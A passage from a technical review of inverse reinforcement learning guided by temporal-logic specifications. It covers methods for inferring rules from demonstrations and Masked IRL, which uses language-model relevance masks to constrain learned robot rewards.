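This is a concave function of the counts, so it has no misleading local maxima. The counts must also obey a flow equation, in which visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other states:

m(s) = start(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) n(s′, a)

All of this would make an easy optimisation problem if the agent could see the state. Because it sees only observations, the counts must also satisfy

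n(s, a) = m(s) Σ O(z | s) σ(a | z)

This equation multiplies one unknown, m(s), by another, σ(a | z), so the problem is no longer convex and an algorithm can get stuck at a local optimum.

Djeumou and colleagues linearise the product mσ around the previous solution, replacing it with m̂σ + (m − m̂)σ̂, where m̂ and σ̂ are the old values. Suppose m̂ is 2 visits and σ̂ is a probability of 0.5, and the new values are 2.2 and 0.6. The true product is 1.32 and the approximation is 1.3. The error is the product of the two changes, 0.2 × 0.1, so it is small when both changes are small. A trust region keeps each new action probability within a set factor of the old one.

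The linearised equations may have no exact solution, so the algorithm adds slack variables, which allow small violations of the equations in exchange for a large penalty in the objective. After each step, it calculates the true visitation counts for the new policy. If the true objective hasn't improved, it discards the policy and repeats the step with a smaller trust region. This procedure leads to a locally optimal policy, which may not be the best one.

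The algorithm incorporates the specification through a second set of visitation counts, which are undiscounted. It builds the product model, finds the states where success is certain, and sums the probabilities of reaching them. Discounted counts would give the wrong answer because they penalise longer routes. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula is worth 0.81 × 0.9² = 0.656 on the short route and 0.9⁵ = 0.590 on the safe route, so a robot maximising the discounted reward would take the short route, which fails more often.

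The requirement also has a slack variable, Γ, so the condition that the algorithm enforces is

P(φ | σ) + Γ ≥ λ

The objective subtracts a fixed penalty for each unit of slack Γ, and the 2022 conference version sets this penalty at 10. If λ is 0.9, a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.85 therefore incurs a penalty of 0.5. The slack keeps the problem solvable when no policy near the current one meets the threshold, but it also allows a large enough reward to outweigh the specification.

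### What the specification added in the experiments

In the Maze test, three corridors lead down from a hallway. The exit is at the bottom of the middle corridor, and traps are at the bottom of the outer two. The agent sees only the walls next to it, so the six cells inside the corridors look identical. An expert who sees the whole maze goes down the middle corridor and up the outer ones. A learner without memory has to use the same action probabilities in all six cells.

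Djeumou and colleagues gave the learner 10 demonstrations. Without a specification, the reward earned by a memoryless policy was 57% lower when the expert could see the whole maze than when the expert's view was also partial. For a policy with 10 memory states, the loss was 18%. Adding the formula G ¬trap, with a required probability of 0.9, almost eliminated the loss in both cases. It also cut the number of iterations to an eighth, but total computing time fell only to about a third because each iteration involved almost twice as many variables.

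They also ran the maze without demonstrations. With only the formula G ¬trap, the agent avoided traps by mostly standing still. When they added the true penalty for each step, it found a policy with the best reward achievable under partial observation, 47.83. So in this maze, one formula and one known penalty were enough to specify the task, and the demonstrations may have contributed little to the good results with the specification.

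The value of the specification varied in the other tests. In Avoid, the agent has to reach an exit without two patrolling players detecting it, and it doesn't know their routes. The agent learned the task only with a specification, which required a probability above 0.98 of remaining undetected until it reached the exit. In Evade, where a faster player tries to intercept the agent, a specification about reaching the exit raised the reward and made it less variable.

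In Intercept, where the agent chases the other player, the formula made no difference. The features already included a reward for a capture and a penalty for an escape, and Djeumou and colleagues explain that these could express the whole requirement. They say the same about the features in Evade, where the formula did help, so having the right features doesn't always make a specification redundant. The demonstrations must also give the learner enough information to weight those features correctly.

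The largest application was a simulated Clearpath Warthog, a wheeled ground robot, in a village with roads, grass and gravel. An expert drove it to a waypoint 10 times. The robot could see four grid cells in each direction and identified terrain correctly 90% of the time. The reward was a weighted sum of five features, for the three types of terrain, elapsed time and reaching the goal. Djeumou and colleagues scored the results with a "true" reward that heavily penalised gravel, although the expert had often driven on it. The specification, "¬gravel U goal", required the robot to reach the goal without first driving on gravel, with probability at least 0.9.

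With the specification, the robot avoided gravel and reached a target from starting points that the demonstrations hadn't used, whereas without it the robot drove on gravel. Djeumou and colleagues report a 294% difference in total reward, but they attribute the higher reward to the learner without the specification. The rest of their account contradicts this, so they probably swapped the two learners in that sentence. The specification clearly helped, but the wording makes 294% an unreliable measure of how much.

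This experiment mainly shows that a specification can override poor demonstrations. The recordings made gravel seem acceptable, but the formula ruled it out. The scores are for policies trained with the formula, so they don't show whether the learned reward itself discourages driving on gravel.

### When the formula narrows the reward

The two routes from the fork show what a specification can do to the reward. Let p be the probability that the robot takes the short route, which satisfies the formula with probability 0.81. The requirement that the formula hold with probability at least 0.9 becomes

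0.81p + (1 − p) ≥ 0.9

so p can be at most 0.1/0.19, or 0.526.

Suppose first that the policy must be a softmax of the reward, as it is for Wen, Papusha and Topcu. Let Δ be the return of the short route minus the return of the safe one. The probability of the short route is then 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), and keeping it at or below 0.526 requires

Δ ≤ log(0.526/0.474) = 0.105

Here the specification rules out every candidate reward that favours the short route by more than 0.105. It sets no lower limit, so the demonstrator might slightly prefer the safe route or do almost anything to avoid the short one. If the demonstrator takes the short route in 30% of many trips, the recordings already imply that Δ is about −0.85, and the formula adds nothing. The formula helps most when there are few recordings. For example, if the demonstrator took the short route on six of ten trips, the recordings alone would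 suggest a Δ of 0.41, and the formula would reduce this to 0.105.

The limit of 0.105 also holds only if the person has no other reason to follow the rule. Someone might strongly prefer the short route but usually take the safe one because their employer insists on it. The softmax model doesn't account for the employer's demand, so it would attribute the person's caution to their own preferences.

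The result is different if the constraint applies only to the policy, as it does for Djeumou and colleagues. The learner then chooses p to maximise entropy plus return, but p can't exceed 0.526. It reaches that limit when Δ is 0.105, and increasing Δ further doesn't change the policy.

| Δ, the return advantage of the short route | Probability of the short route with the constraint | Probability without the constraint |
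|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.526 | 0.881 |
| 20 | 0.526 | Almost 1 |

If a demonstrator follows the same constraint and takes the short route in 52.6% of trips, every Δ of 0.105 or more fits. A learner unaware of the constraint would conclude that Δ is exactly 0.105, so telling it about the constraint makes the ambiguity set larger. This is still an improvement if the demonstrator was following the constraint, because the single answer could be badly wrong. Unlike a restriction on rewards, a constraint on the policy changes the behavioural model, so it can enlarge the set.

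*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves this more generally for constraints on expected costs. Whenever such a constraint affects an expert's choices, the ambiguity set grows beyond the potential shaping that maximum causal entropy IRL normally leaves. In the paper's example, an expert chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, and would take the second 88% of the time if a constraint didn't cap it at 75%. The expert therefore takes it exactly 75% of the time, which any reward difference of about 1.1 or more would explain.

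They also explain why ignoring the rule can seem to work. Under an entropy-based model, an expert who follows a constraint behaves exactly like an unconstrained expert who receives a penalty for the restricted behaviour. For a demonstrator at the fork with a Δ of 2, the equivalent penalty is about 10 per unit of failure probability. The short route fails with probability 0.19, so the penalty subtracts about 1.9 from Δ and leaves 0.105. A learner that ignores the rule learns this net value, which predicts behaviour at the fork perfectly. But if someone paves over the gravel, the demonstrator will take the short route 88% of the time, while the learned reward still predicts 53%.

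Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to transfer to slightly different dynamics and to any level of the constraint only if the learner has recovered the true reward up to an added constant. One way to achieve this is to restrict the reward to known features. Their test requires that no nonzero combination of the features can be built from potential shaping and the constraint's costs. If the rule limits time spent on gravel and the reward also has a feature for gravel, the test fails because the learner can't tell how much of the expert's avoidance of gravel comes from the rule.

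Demonstrations that break the rule can make the reward grow without limit. Suppose the demonstrator takes the short route in 70% of trips, and its trips therefore satisfy the formula with a probability of only 0.867. If the learner may take that route in at most 52.6% of trips, it can't match the demonstrations, so each update raises the reward for the short route.

A slack variable prevents this but distorts the reward. With a penalty of 10 per unit of missing probability, each unit of p above the limit adds a penalty of 1.9. The learner then matches the 70% when Δ is 2.75, compared with 0.85 without a specification, so the rule meant to keep the robot off gravel makes the reward more favourable to the short, gravelly route. A robot that later used this reward without the formula would take that route 94% of the time.

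The ground robot's demonstrations often crossed gravel, so something similar could have happened there. The update raises the weight for gravel whenever the learner, constrained by the specification, spends less time on gravel than the expert did. Testing this would require planning again with the learned reward and no specification. Until someone has done that for a particular reward, it is safer to use the reward only with its specification.

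### More recent uses of a given formula

*LfD with STL* (2020) extracts rewards from demonstrations and from tasks written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for quantities that vary continuously. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (2026) uses a formal description of the task to repair the demonstrations. Repairing them first could avoid the conflict at the fork, where the learner had to explain rule-breaking trips as a preference. But the repaired trips would be weaker evidence of what the demonstrator wanted, because part of each would come from the formula.

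Other recent methods use the formula to define the task, so they don't need to infer a reward. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) trains a single policy to carry out many LTL instructions. It turns each instruction into an automaton and gives a positive reward for actions that lead to the automaton's accepting states, which count towards success, and zero for all other actions.

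Even when the formula is known, turning it into a reward takes care. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reports that most methods for learning LTL tasks use a product model. An early design from 2014 added a simple discounted reward, but later work proved that this doesn't guarantee the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. Discounting alone can cause this failure, as it did at the fork, where it favoured the short route.

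*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) teaches a robot individual behaviours from labelled demonstrations and gives it a formula only when someone wants it to do something. The robot then combines the behaviours to satisfy the formula, even if no demonstration contained that combination. Because the formula states the goal, nobody has to infer from the demonstrations why the demonstrator acted as they did. This suits tasks that a person can fully describe. It helps less with preferences that people show in their behaviour but would struggle to write down, such as how much longer a drive they would accept to stay on the road.

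## Inferring a specification when nobody can write one

A person may know which trips are acceptable without being able to write the rule in temporal logic. In that case, the learner can search for a formula that explains the demonstrations. The review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes learning from examples of good and sometimes bad behaviour as the main alternative to stating a specification explicitly.

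### Many formulas fit the same demonstrations

Demonstrations leave the formula ambiguous, just as they leave the reward ambiguous. The formula "true" fits any set of demonstrations because every trajectory satisfies it, but it would let a robot do anything. A formula that lists the demonstrations and forbids everything else also fits, but it would prevent the robot from doing anything new.

A few demonstrations are consistent with many specifications. Suppose a robot makes ten moves, each in one of four directions. There are about a million possible sequences of moves, and a specification could pick out any set of them as acceptable. Five different demonstrations show that five sequences are acceptable, but leave open whether the others are. Examples of unacceptable behaviour would help, but *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*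 (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) points out that it can be unsafe to ask someone to spill a drink or crash into an obstacle.

### Comparing the demonstrations with chance

One way to choose a formula is to ask how surprising it would be for the demonstrations to satisfy it by accident. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, turn this into a score. Let p be the fraction of demonstrations that satisfy a formula, and q the probability that a robot choosing its actions uniformly at random would satisfy it. The score is

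D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

if p is at least q, and zero otherwise.

The score comes from the maximum-entropy principle. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that the demonstrator behaves as randomly as possible while satisfying the rule with probability p. Compared with random behaviour, this makes every trajectory that satisfies the rule p/q times as likely, and every other trajectory (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely. If all formulas are equally likely beforehand, a formula's probability after n demonstrations is roughly proportional to exp(nD).

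The following made-up frequencies are for ten drives to a goal.

| Formula | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Chance of satisfying it at random | Score D |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0 |
| F goal | 10 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| ¬gravel U goal | 9 of 10 | 0.05 | 2.38 |
| A list of the ten demonstrations | 10 of 10 | 0.00001 | 11.5 |

The rule about gravel is about two million times as probable as "F goal", even though one demonstration breaks it. The criterion rules out the formula "true", which scores zero because any behavior satisfies it, but the list scores far higher than the sensible rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if the same demonstrations satisfy two formulas and one formula is stricter, the stricter one always scores at least as high. Excluding the list therefore requires restricting the candidate formulas.

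The score also depends on where the demonstrations took place. Suppose the only gravel is a small patch in a corner, so that random driving satisfies the gravel rule with probability 0.38 instead of 0.05. Even if all ten demonstrations satisfied both formulas, the gravel rule would be only 1.7 times as probable as "F goal".

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that already had the goals of reaching a charging tile and avoiding lava. Five demonstrations were meant to teach it to also visit a drying tile before charging if it had been in water. The researchers wrote a small grammar that generated 930 candidate formulas from four tile colours. The search skips a formula when a stricter one fits just as many demonstrations, so it had to calculate the chance probability for only 172 of them. It found the intended rule in about 95 seconds. The test covered only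 one rule in one small environment, and the grammar was well suited to it.

They also show why a rule can transfer better than a reward. Maximum-entropy IRL learned a reward for charging and avoiding lava that worked on the original map. After they removed one charging tile, the best route under the same reward went through lava. A rule against lava forbids any route through lava on either map.

Sometimes a demonstration seems to break a rule only because a sensor failed. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) replaces each recording with a group of similar ones and requires the formula to fit at least one recording in each group. This protects a correct formula from recording errors, but it also lets more formulas fit.

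### Putting a prior on familiar kinds of rule

Many tasks combine a few familiar kinds of rule. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) uses three templates: something must always hold, a subtask must eventually happen, and one subtask must come before another. The learner draws formulas from a prior over combinations of these templates, then uses Bayes' rule to produce a probability distribution over formulas.

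Each extra clause doubles the likelihood of a demonstration that satisfies the whole formula, because N clauses have 2ᴺ combinations of true and false, and only one makes them all true. If ten demonstrations satisfy a formula, adding a clause that they all satisfy multiplies the formula's likelihood by 1,024. When Shah and colleagues used a likelihood that ignored the number of clauses, simple and uninformative formulas kept much of the probability.

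This is also a comparison with chance, but it assumes that random behaviour satisfies each clause with probability one half. It needs no model of the environment, which makes it easy to reuse, but it can overstate the evidence for a clause. If there is gravel in only one corner, most random drives would avoid it, yet ten demonstrations that avoid it would still favour the clause "never enter gravel" by a factor of 1,024.

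Shah and colleagues collected 71 demonstrations from six people setting a dinner table. The true rules were to keep both wrists away from a centrepiece, to place whichever pieces the meal required, and to put down the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. With one prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With another, which favours longer chains of subtasks, the learner added rules about order. After all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula also required the fork to come before the spoon, and in only four demonstrations had the spoon come first.

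The learner had treated a real habit in the demonstrations as a requirement. Shah and colleagues call such extra rules harmless in the sense that a robot following them still sets the table correctly. But the robot might wait for a missing fork when it could have put down the spoon.

Examples of failure don't necessarily solve this. In a test on 24 simulated air-combat missions, an expert labelled whether each objective had been achieved. Formulas learned with the better prior predicted these labels with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.67 to 0.88, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for neural networks. But the formula for losing no more than 25% of friendly aircraft also required shooting down 75% of the enemy's. The two often happened together, and too few missions had one without the other.

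### Asking what breaking the rule would have saved

A long detour suggests that the demonstrator had a reason for it, so it is stronger evidence of a rule than a habit that adds no distance. Chou and colleagues build on this idea by assuming that the demonstrator minimises an objective, such as distance, while obeying an unknown formula. If a candidate formula would have allowed a trajectory with a much lower objective value, it can't be the whole rule, because the demonstrator would have taken that trajectory.

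Suppose someone drives six moves to the goal when a three-move route crosses gravel. "F goal" allows the shorter route, so the learner rejects that formula. But demonstrators aren't perfectly efficient, so Chou and colleagues allow the demonstrated cost to exceed the best possible cost by up to a fraction δ. The learner then rejects a formula only if it allows a trajectory that costs less than 1/(1 + δ) of the demonstrated cost. In their robot-arm experiment δ was 0.7, so the threshold was 59%. With that threshold, the learner would still reject "F goal" if the shortest route took three moves, but not if it took four, which is 67% of the demonstrated cost.

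The algorithm proposes the shortest formula that fits the demonstrations, then runs a planner to look for a lower-cost trajectory that satisfies it. If the planner finds one, the next formula must exclude that trajectory. These exclusions rule out the formula "true", which every trajectory satisfies, and the preference for short formulas keeps the algorithm from simply listing the demonstrations. Chou and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the shortest formula that makes the demonstrations optimal, provided that the planner always finds a lower-cost trajectory when one exists and the algorithm can express the true formula.

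Several formulas can still make the same demonstration optimal. In one example, a robot has to visit a mug, then a coffee machine and then a goal. On one map, the most efficient route to the goal already passed the coffee machine, so the learner didn't discover that the robot had to visit the machine before the goal. On a second map, the demonstrator doubled back to the coffee machine before going to the goal, and the learner inferred the missing rule from this detour. A new environment can help distinguish two rewards in the same way.

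The robot arm had to press a tap, grasp a cup and deliver it, keeping the cup within certain angles after grasping it. The learner used two demonstrations in virtual reality and proposed two formulas that were too weak before finding the correct one. Each attempt took about 30 minutes. Both demonstrations also passed through an irrelevant region, but the learner didn't turn this into a rule because passing through it took no extra effort.

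The method depends on knowing what the demonstrator wanted to minimise. Someone may avoid gravel because it wears out the tyres, but would cross it if the detour were long enough. A learner that leaves tyre wear out of the cost will wrongly infer a rule against crossing gravel. Chou and colleagues can also learn the cost in some cases, and they recovered both the cost weights and the formula from four demonstrations of a simulated quadrotor. But for general formulas with an unknown cost, their search may never finish.

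### Learning a rule and a policy together

Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, short for "inverse logic-constraint learning", apply similar reasoning when the task reward is known and the rule is not. Their method alternates between two searches:

- A genetic algorithm looks for a formula that all the demonstrations satisfy and that as many trajectories as possible from earlier policies violate. It changes formulas by swapping their parts, inserting operators and adjusting thresholds, and it penalises long formulas.
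- Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that earns the most reward while obeying the new formula. Its trajectories become further examples for the next formula to exclude.

After several rounds, the learner keeps the formula whose policy acts most like the expert. Because the learner knows the reward, it can attribute unexplained losses of reward to a rule, which avoids much of the confusion between preferences and constraints that arose at the fork.

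Cho and colleagues ran experiments on two navigation tasks, one wiping task, and one task in which a gripper inserts a peg into a shallow hole. The rules included visiting coloured regions in order and pressing on a surface only between two points. The learner had 20 demonstrations for each navigation task and 100 for each of the others. Three of the five baselines learned constraints on individual states and actions, and the other two were imitation methods that divide behaviour into stages.

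The new method had the lowest rate of violations in every task. In new environments, the baselines broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of trajectories, except for one baseline in the wiping task. But the new method still broke it in 63.3% of trajectories when inserting pegs into holes at new angles. A trajectory counted as a violation if it broke the rule at any moment, and the measured size of the violations was small.

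Cho and colleagues also took example formulas from each task and looked only at trajectories that satisfied them. On average, 7.8% of these trajectories broke the true rule, so much of the 63.3% seems to come from policies that didn't obey the learned formula, not from the formula itself. The formula for visiting red, green and blue in order had a higher violation rate, 18.5%. Its outermost operator is "until red", so a robot that starts in red satisfies it without visiting anything else.

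A real robot arm also inserted a peg into holes tilted at −25, 60 and 90 degrees using a learned rule, after four more hours of policy training for each hole.

### Asking about sequences nobody has shown

The learner can also ask the demonstrator for information. *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses queries to learn an automaton, then learns a reward on the product model. Each query is a sequence of subgoals, such as "trees, barrels, buildings". The demonstrator carries out the sequence and reports whether it completed the task. If it did, the demonstrator records several demonstrations of it.

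If two histories lead to different answers when followed by the same subgoals, the automaton needs separate memory states for them. Once the learner has a candidate automaton, it trains a neural network to predict rewards from the surroundings, the memory state and the action. It then tests the resulting policy. If the policy succeeds too rarely, the learner looks for a sequence that the automaton misclassifies and starts another round.

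In the hardest task, a simulated aircraft had to visit regions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0 again, and any other order meant failure. An early automaton recognised the correct sequence but wrongly allowed the aircraft to recover after a mistake. The learner found the correct automaton within three rounds. On ten new maps, its policy succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 11% for a method that recorded which regions the aircraft had visited and 0.3% for one without memory. A list of visited regions can't distinguish a first visit to region 0 from a second. In a simpler task, where such a list was almost enough, the learner's policy succeeded 95% of the time and the method using the list succeeded 93% of the time.

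These results measure task completion, so they don't show that the learned reward matches the demonstrator's. The stopping rule also depends on success, so an automaton can pass even if it is wrong about sequences the policy rarely produces.

Labelling a recording may take less effort than carrying out every query. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a learner whose user labels sequences as acceptable or unacceptable and can also answer questions in ordinary language. Each label removes every formula inconsistent with it. If every label removed half the candidates, 20 labels would reduce a million formulas to one. The learner can also restrict its questions to sequences possible in the environment, but it then can't distinguish between formulas that differ only on impossible sequences.

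### Merging demonstrations into an automaton

Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, learn an automaton from demonstrations without asking questions. They arrange the demonstrations in a tree that branches wherever two of them diverge, then merge states that seem to have similar futures. Before any merging, the tree accepts only the demonstrated sequences. If all the states were merged into one, the automaton would accept any sequence of the observed events. A parameter controls how much the learner merges, and they say that choosing it correctly is an open problem.

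They reran the charging task with the same five demonstrations Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used. With moderate merging, the automaton required the robot to dry off after entering water. It also required the robot to reach the charger one step after leaving the drying tile, because every demonstration that visited the tile happened to do so. With more aggressive merging, the automaton lost the drying rule and required only that the robot reach the charger.

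To prevent this, Watanabe and colleagues supply a safety formula and allow the learner to merge two states only if they have the same status under that formula. The resulting automaton was small and never accepted an unsafe sequence. But whoever wrote the formula had already written most of the rule that the learner was supposed to infer from the demonstrations, because the formula prohibited lava and prohibited charging for ten steps after entering water unless the robot visited the drying tile first.

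The automaton also records how often the demonstrator chose each continuation, which the learner treats as a preference. From 1,000 simulated demonstrations of an underwater robot visiting a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, the learner recovered the probability of each choice to within 0.02. These probabilities represented preferences by design, but a real demonstrator might visit the shipwreck first because it is closer.

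Reactive synthesis then computes a strategy that completes the learned task however the surroundings behave. When the fish could move, the algorithm found six trade-offs between energy use and following the demonstrator's preferences. The strategies completed the task in all 1,000 simulated runs. The synthesis guarantee covers only the learned automaton and the safety formula, so a strategy may break any rule missing from both.

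### Where the extra information comes from

A formula calculated from the demonstrations adds no new evidence about the demonstrator, so if it narrows the ambiguity set, the narrowing must come from the calculation's other inputs.

Much of it comes from the prior over formulas, including the choice of which formulas to consider. In the example with ten moves, a specification has to settle whether each of about a million sequences is acceptable, but choosing one formula from 930 takes only ten yes-or-no answers. In the charging task, the same five demonstrations produced a rule about reaching the charger in one step under one method but not the other, because the grammar that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues wrote had no operator for "next". A person has to judge whether such rules are plausible, or get that judgement elsewhere, such as from a language model.

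The choice of propositions also adds information, since no search over formulas will find a rule about gravel unless gravel is among the propositions. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues told the learner which tile colours to consider, and Shah and colleagues defined when each dish was in place. Cho and colleagues gave every method in their comparison the features used in the true rules. Chou and colleagues can learn the boundaries of regions, but they still specify the number of regions.

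Answers to queries, by contrast, add new evidence. The demonstrator might never set a table with the spoon before the fork, but can say whether that order would be acceptable, so one answer could resolve an ambiguity that remained after 71 demonstrations.

The distinction matters when someone uses a learned formula as the specification in one of the earlier IRL methods. If the learner fits the reward to the same demonstrations, it counts their evidence twice. The fork came before the spoon in 94% of the table-setting demonstrations, and a specification would turn this habit into a requirement. Keeping the probability distribution over formulas, as Shah and colleagues do, would at least preserve the uncertainty about whether the rule exists.

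## Using language to say what matters

Someone who couldn't write "¬gravel U goal" can still tell a robot to keep off the gravel or stay away from the laptop. The instruction is new evidence about what the person wants, unlike a formula calculated from the demonstrations. The learner can use the instruction as a label that selects one of many rewards, although this rules out no rewards by itself. The learner can also use it as a statement about which parts of the state matter, which does rule out some rewards.

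### Instructions as labels

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, trained a single neural network to produce rewards for many household tasks from an instruction, such as "go to the fruit bowl", and images of the agent's surroundings. They fitted it by maximum causal entropy IRL, with 10 demonstrations for each of 1,004 tasks in simulated houses.

The rewards transferred better than a policy did. In houses new to the network, an agent that planned with the learned reward completed 36.4% of tasks, while a network that turned instructions directly into actions completed 8.5%.

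The planning agent knew the layout of each new house. An agent that had to learn by trial and error completed only 14.9% of tasks there, even with a shaping term to guide it. With the same shaping term, it completed 57.5% when the network had trained on the true rewards. Fu and colleagues suggest that the rewards from IRL contain small errors that don't affect the best route but mislead an agent that hasn't found the goal yet. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2020) also conditions the reward on an instruction, and generates new goals for existing trajectories to vary the network's training data.

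Conditioning lets tasks share data, since a network that has seen many tasks involving cups can learn what "cup" refers to. But conditioning doesn't restrict the reward for any single instruction. In the earlier rooms, where the demonstrated route was always far from the laptop and near a person, weights of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) on these two features explained the recordings equally well. Labeling every recording "Stay away from the laptop" would have the same effect as labeling it "task 7": all three would still fit, because nothing in the likelihood connects the word "laptop" to the laptop feature. The network might learn that connection from recordings of other tasks, but only if the two features vary separately in them.

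### Ruling out rewards with a relevance mask

A relevance mask is a list of zeros and ones that marks which parts of the state the reward should depend on. For "Stay away from the laptop", the mask over the laptop and person features is (1, 0), so the reward must stay the same when only the person feature changes.

Changing the person feature from 0 to 1 changes the reward by 2 under weights of (0, 2) and by 1 under (1, 1), so the mask rules out both and leaves only (2, 0). With the recordings alone, the three candidates' predictions for the route far from the laptop in the new room ranged from 11.9% to 88.1%. With the mask added, the prediction is 88.1%.

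The recordings are needed to determine whether to avoid the laptop or approach it, since "Stay close to the laptop" would produce the same mask. They are also needed to determine how strong the preference is. They show that the two weights add up to 2, and the mask assigns all of that to the laptop.

### How Masked IRL uses the mask

Hwang and colleagues presented Masked IRL, a method based on this idea, at the robotics conference ICRA in 2026. Their robot arm's state consists of 19 numbers: three for the position of its hand, nine for the hand's rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. The language model GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of these numbers, and marks each one as relevant or irrelevant. For "Stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop and excludes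 the other 13.

The prompt includes some advice from the researchers, such as considering only horizontal distance for bulky objects like the person. It also gives the directions of the hand's axes, which the model needs for instructions about keeping the cup upright.

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024) describes an earlier system in which GPT-4 decided whether each type and colour of object was relevant, and a person could correct its choices. That system used the result to learn a policy directly. Hwang and colleagues use the mask to train a reward, through an additional loss:

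L_mask = E[ Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)| ]

Here ℓ is the instruction, mⱼ is the mask's value for component j, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise between 0 and 1 added to component j only. The sum runs over all components and all states in a demonstration, and E is the average over demonstrations and noise. Relevant components have mⱼ = 1 and add nothing to the loss. For an irrelevant component, the loss is how much the noise changes the reward.

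The complete objective adds this to the usual maximum-entropy loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations:

J = L_IRL + λ L_mask

The positive number λ sets the mask's weight in the objective. Hwang and colleagues used 10 in simulation and 1 for the real robot. The following table applies the objective to the laptop and person features, with λ = 10 and each route treated as a single state.

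| Weights (laptop, person) | Loss from one demonstration | Masking loss | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| (0, 2) | 0.13 | 1 | 10.13 |
| (1, 1) | 0.13 | 0.5 | 5.13 |

Any positive λ would select (2, 0) here, because the demonstrations don't distinguish the three. The size of λ matters only when the demonstrations and the mask conflict. The learner can then keep some dependence on a component that the mask excludes, if the demonstrations support it strongly enough.

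A hard mask instead sets every irrelevant component to zero before the reward network receives the state. If the mask wrongly excludes the laptop's position, the reward cannot depend on it, no matter how many demonstrations are provided.

The reward network also takes the instruction as an input. A language encoder turns the instruction into numbers that rescale and shift each component of the state, so the network can learn to shrink the components that the instruction makes irrelevant. This lets the trained network respond to a new instruction without a new mask.

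### Working out what "stay away" means

People often leave out part of an instruction. "Stay away" could refer to the laptop, the table or the person, and a mask based on those two words alone would have to keep all three. Hwang and colleagues use another language model, GPT-5, to fill in the missing part. The model receives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same start and end points, then looks for differences between the two paths that the instruction could explain.

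If the demonstration stays farther from the laptop than the shortest path does, GPT-5 can expand "Stay away" to "Stay away from the laptop". If the demonstration avoids two objects, GPT-5 returns an instruction for each, and both become training examples. GPT-4o then makes the masks from the expanded instructions.

Comparing the demonstration with the shortest path helps separate what the demonstrator chose from what the task required. Any path to a coaster beside the laptop, including the shortest, has to end near the laptop. But the demonstration is now used twice, as it was when a learned formula became a specification. It determines what the instruction means, and the learner then fits the reward to it under the resulting mask. If a demonstrator meant the table but happened to swing wide of the laptop, the clarified instruction could wrongly identify the laptop as what matters.

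### What Masked IRL gained

The simulated experiments used five features: the distances from the mug to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the mug's orientation. A preference gives each feature a weight of 1, −1 or 0. Excluding the case where every weight is zero, there are 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences. Hwang and colleagues trained the network on 40 of them, briefly trained it further on 30 others, and tested it on new arrangements of the objects. They measured the win rate, or how often the learned reward gives the better of two trajectories the higher score.

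The main baseline used the same network and instructions without the masking loss, so the comparison isolates the effect of the mask. Masked IRL's win rate was up to 15% higher, and the baseline needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it. Five demonstrations per preference were enough for good results.

Hard masking also beat the baseline when the researchers supplied perfect masks. Hwang and colleagues report that its performance degraded sharply with imperfect masks from GPT-4o, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Masked IRL still improved on the baseline with the same imperfect masks.

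To test vague instructions, Hwang and colleagues took six preferences, each about a single object, and removed either the object (leaving "Stay close") or the relation (leaving "Table"). GPT-5 recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. The table compares the masks GPT-4o produced from each kind of instruction with the correct masks.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
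| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

Precision is the fraction of components marked relevant that really are relevant. Recall is the fraction of relevant components that the mask keeps, and F1 combines the two. The paper's caption says that clarifying instructions improved every metric, but recall fell from 0.910 to 0.882. The fall is about as large as the measurement uncertainty, so it may be due to chance.

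Low precision leaves some ambiguity in place, whereas low recall can exclude the true reward. Clarification clearly improved precision, but there was no sign that it improved recall.

Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a win rate 21.4% higher than the baseline with vague instructions on preferences outside the training set. This gain combines the effects of masking and clarification. It is also somewhat larger than should be expected in practice, because Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate set of results.

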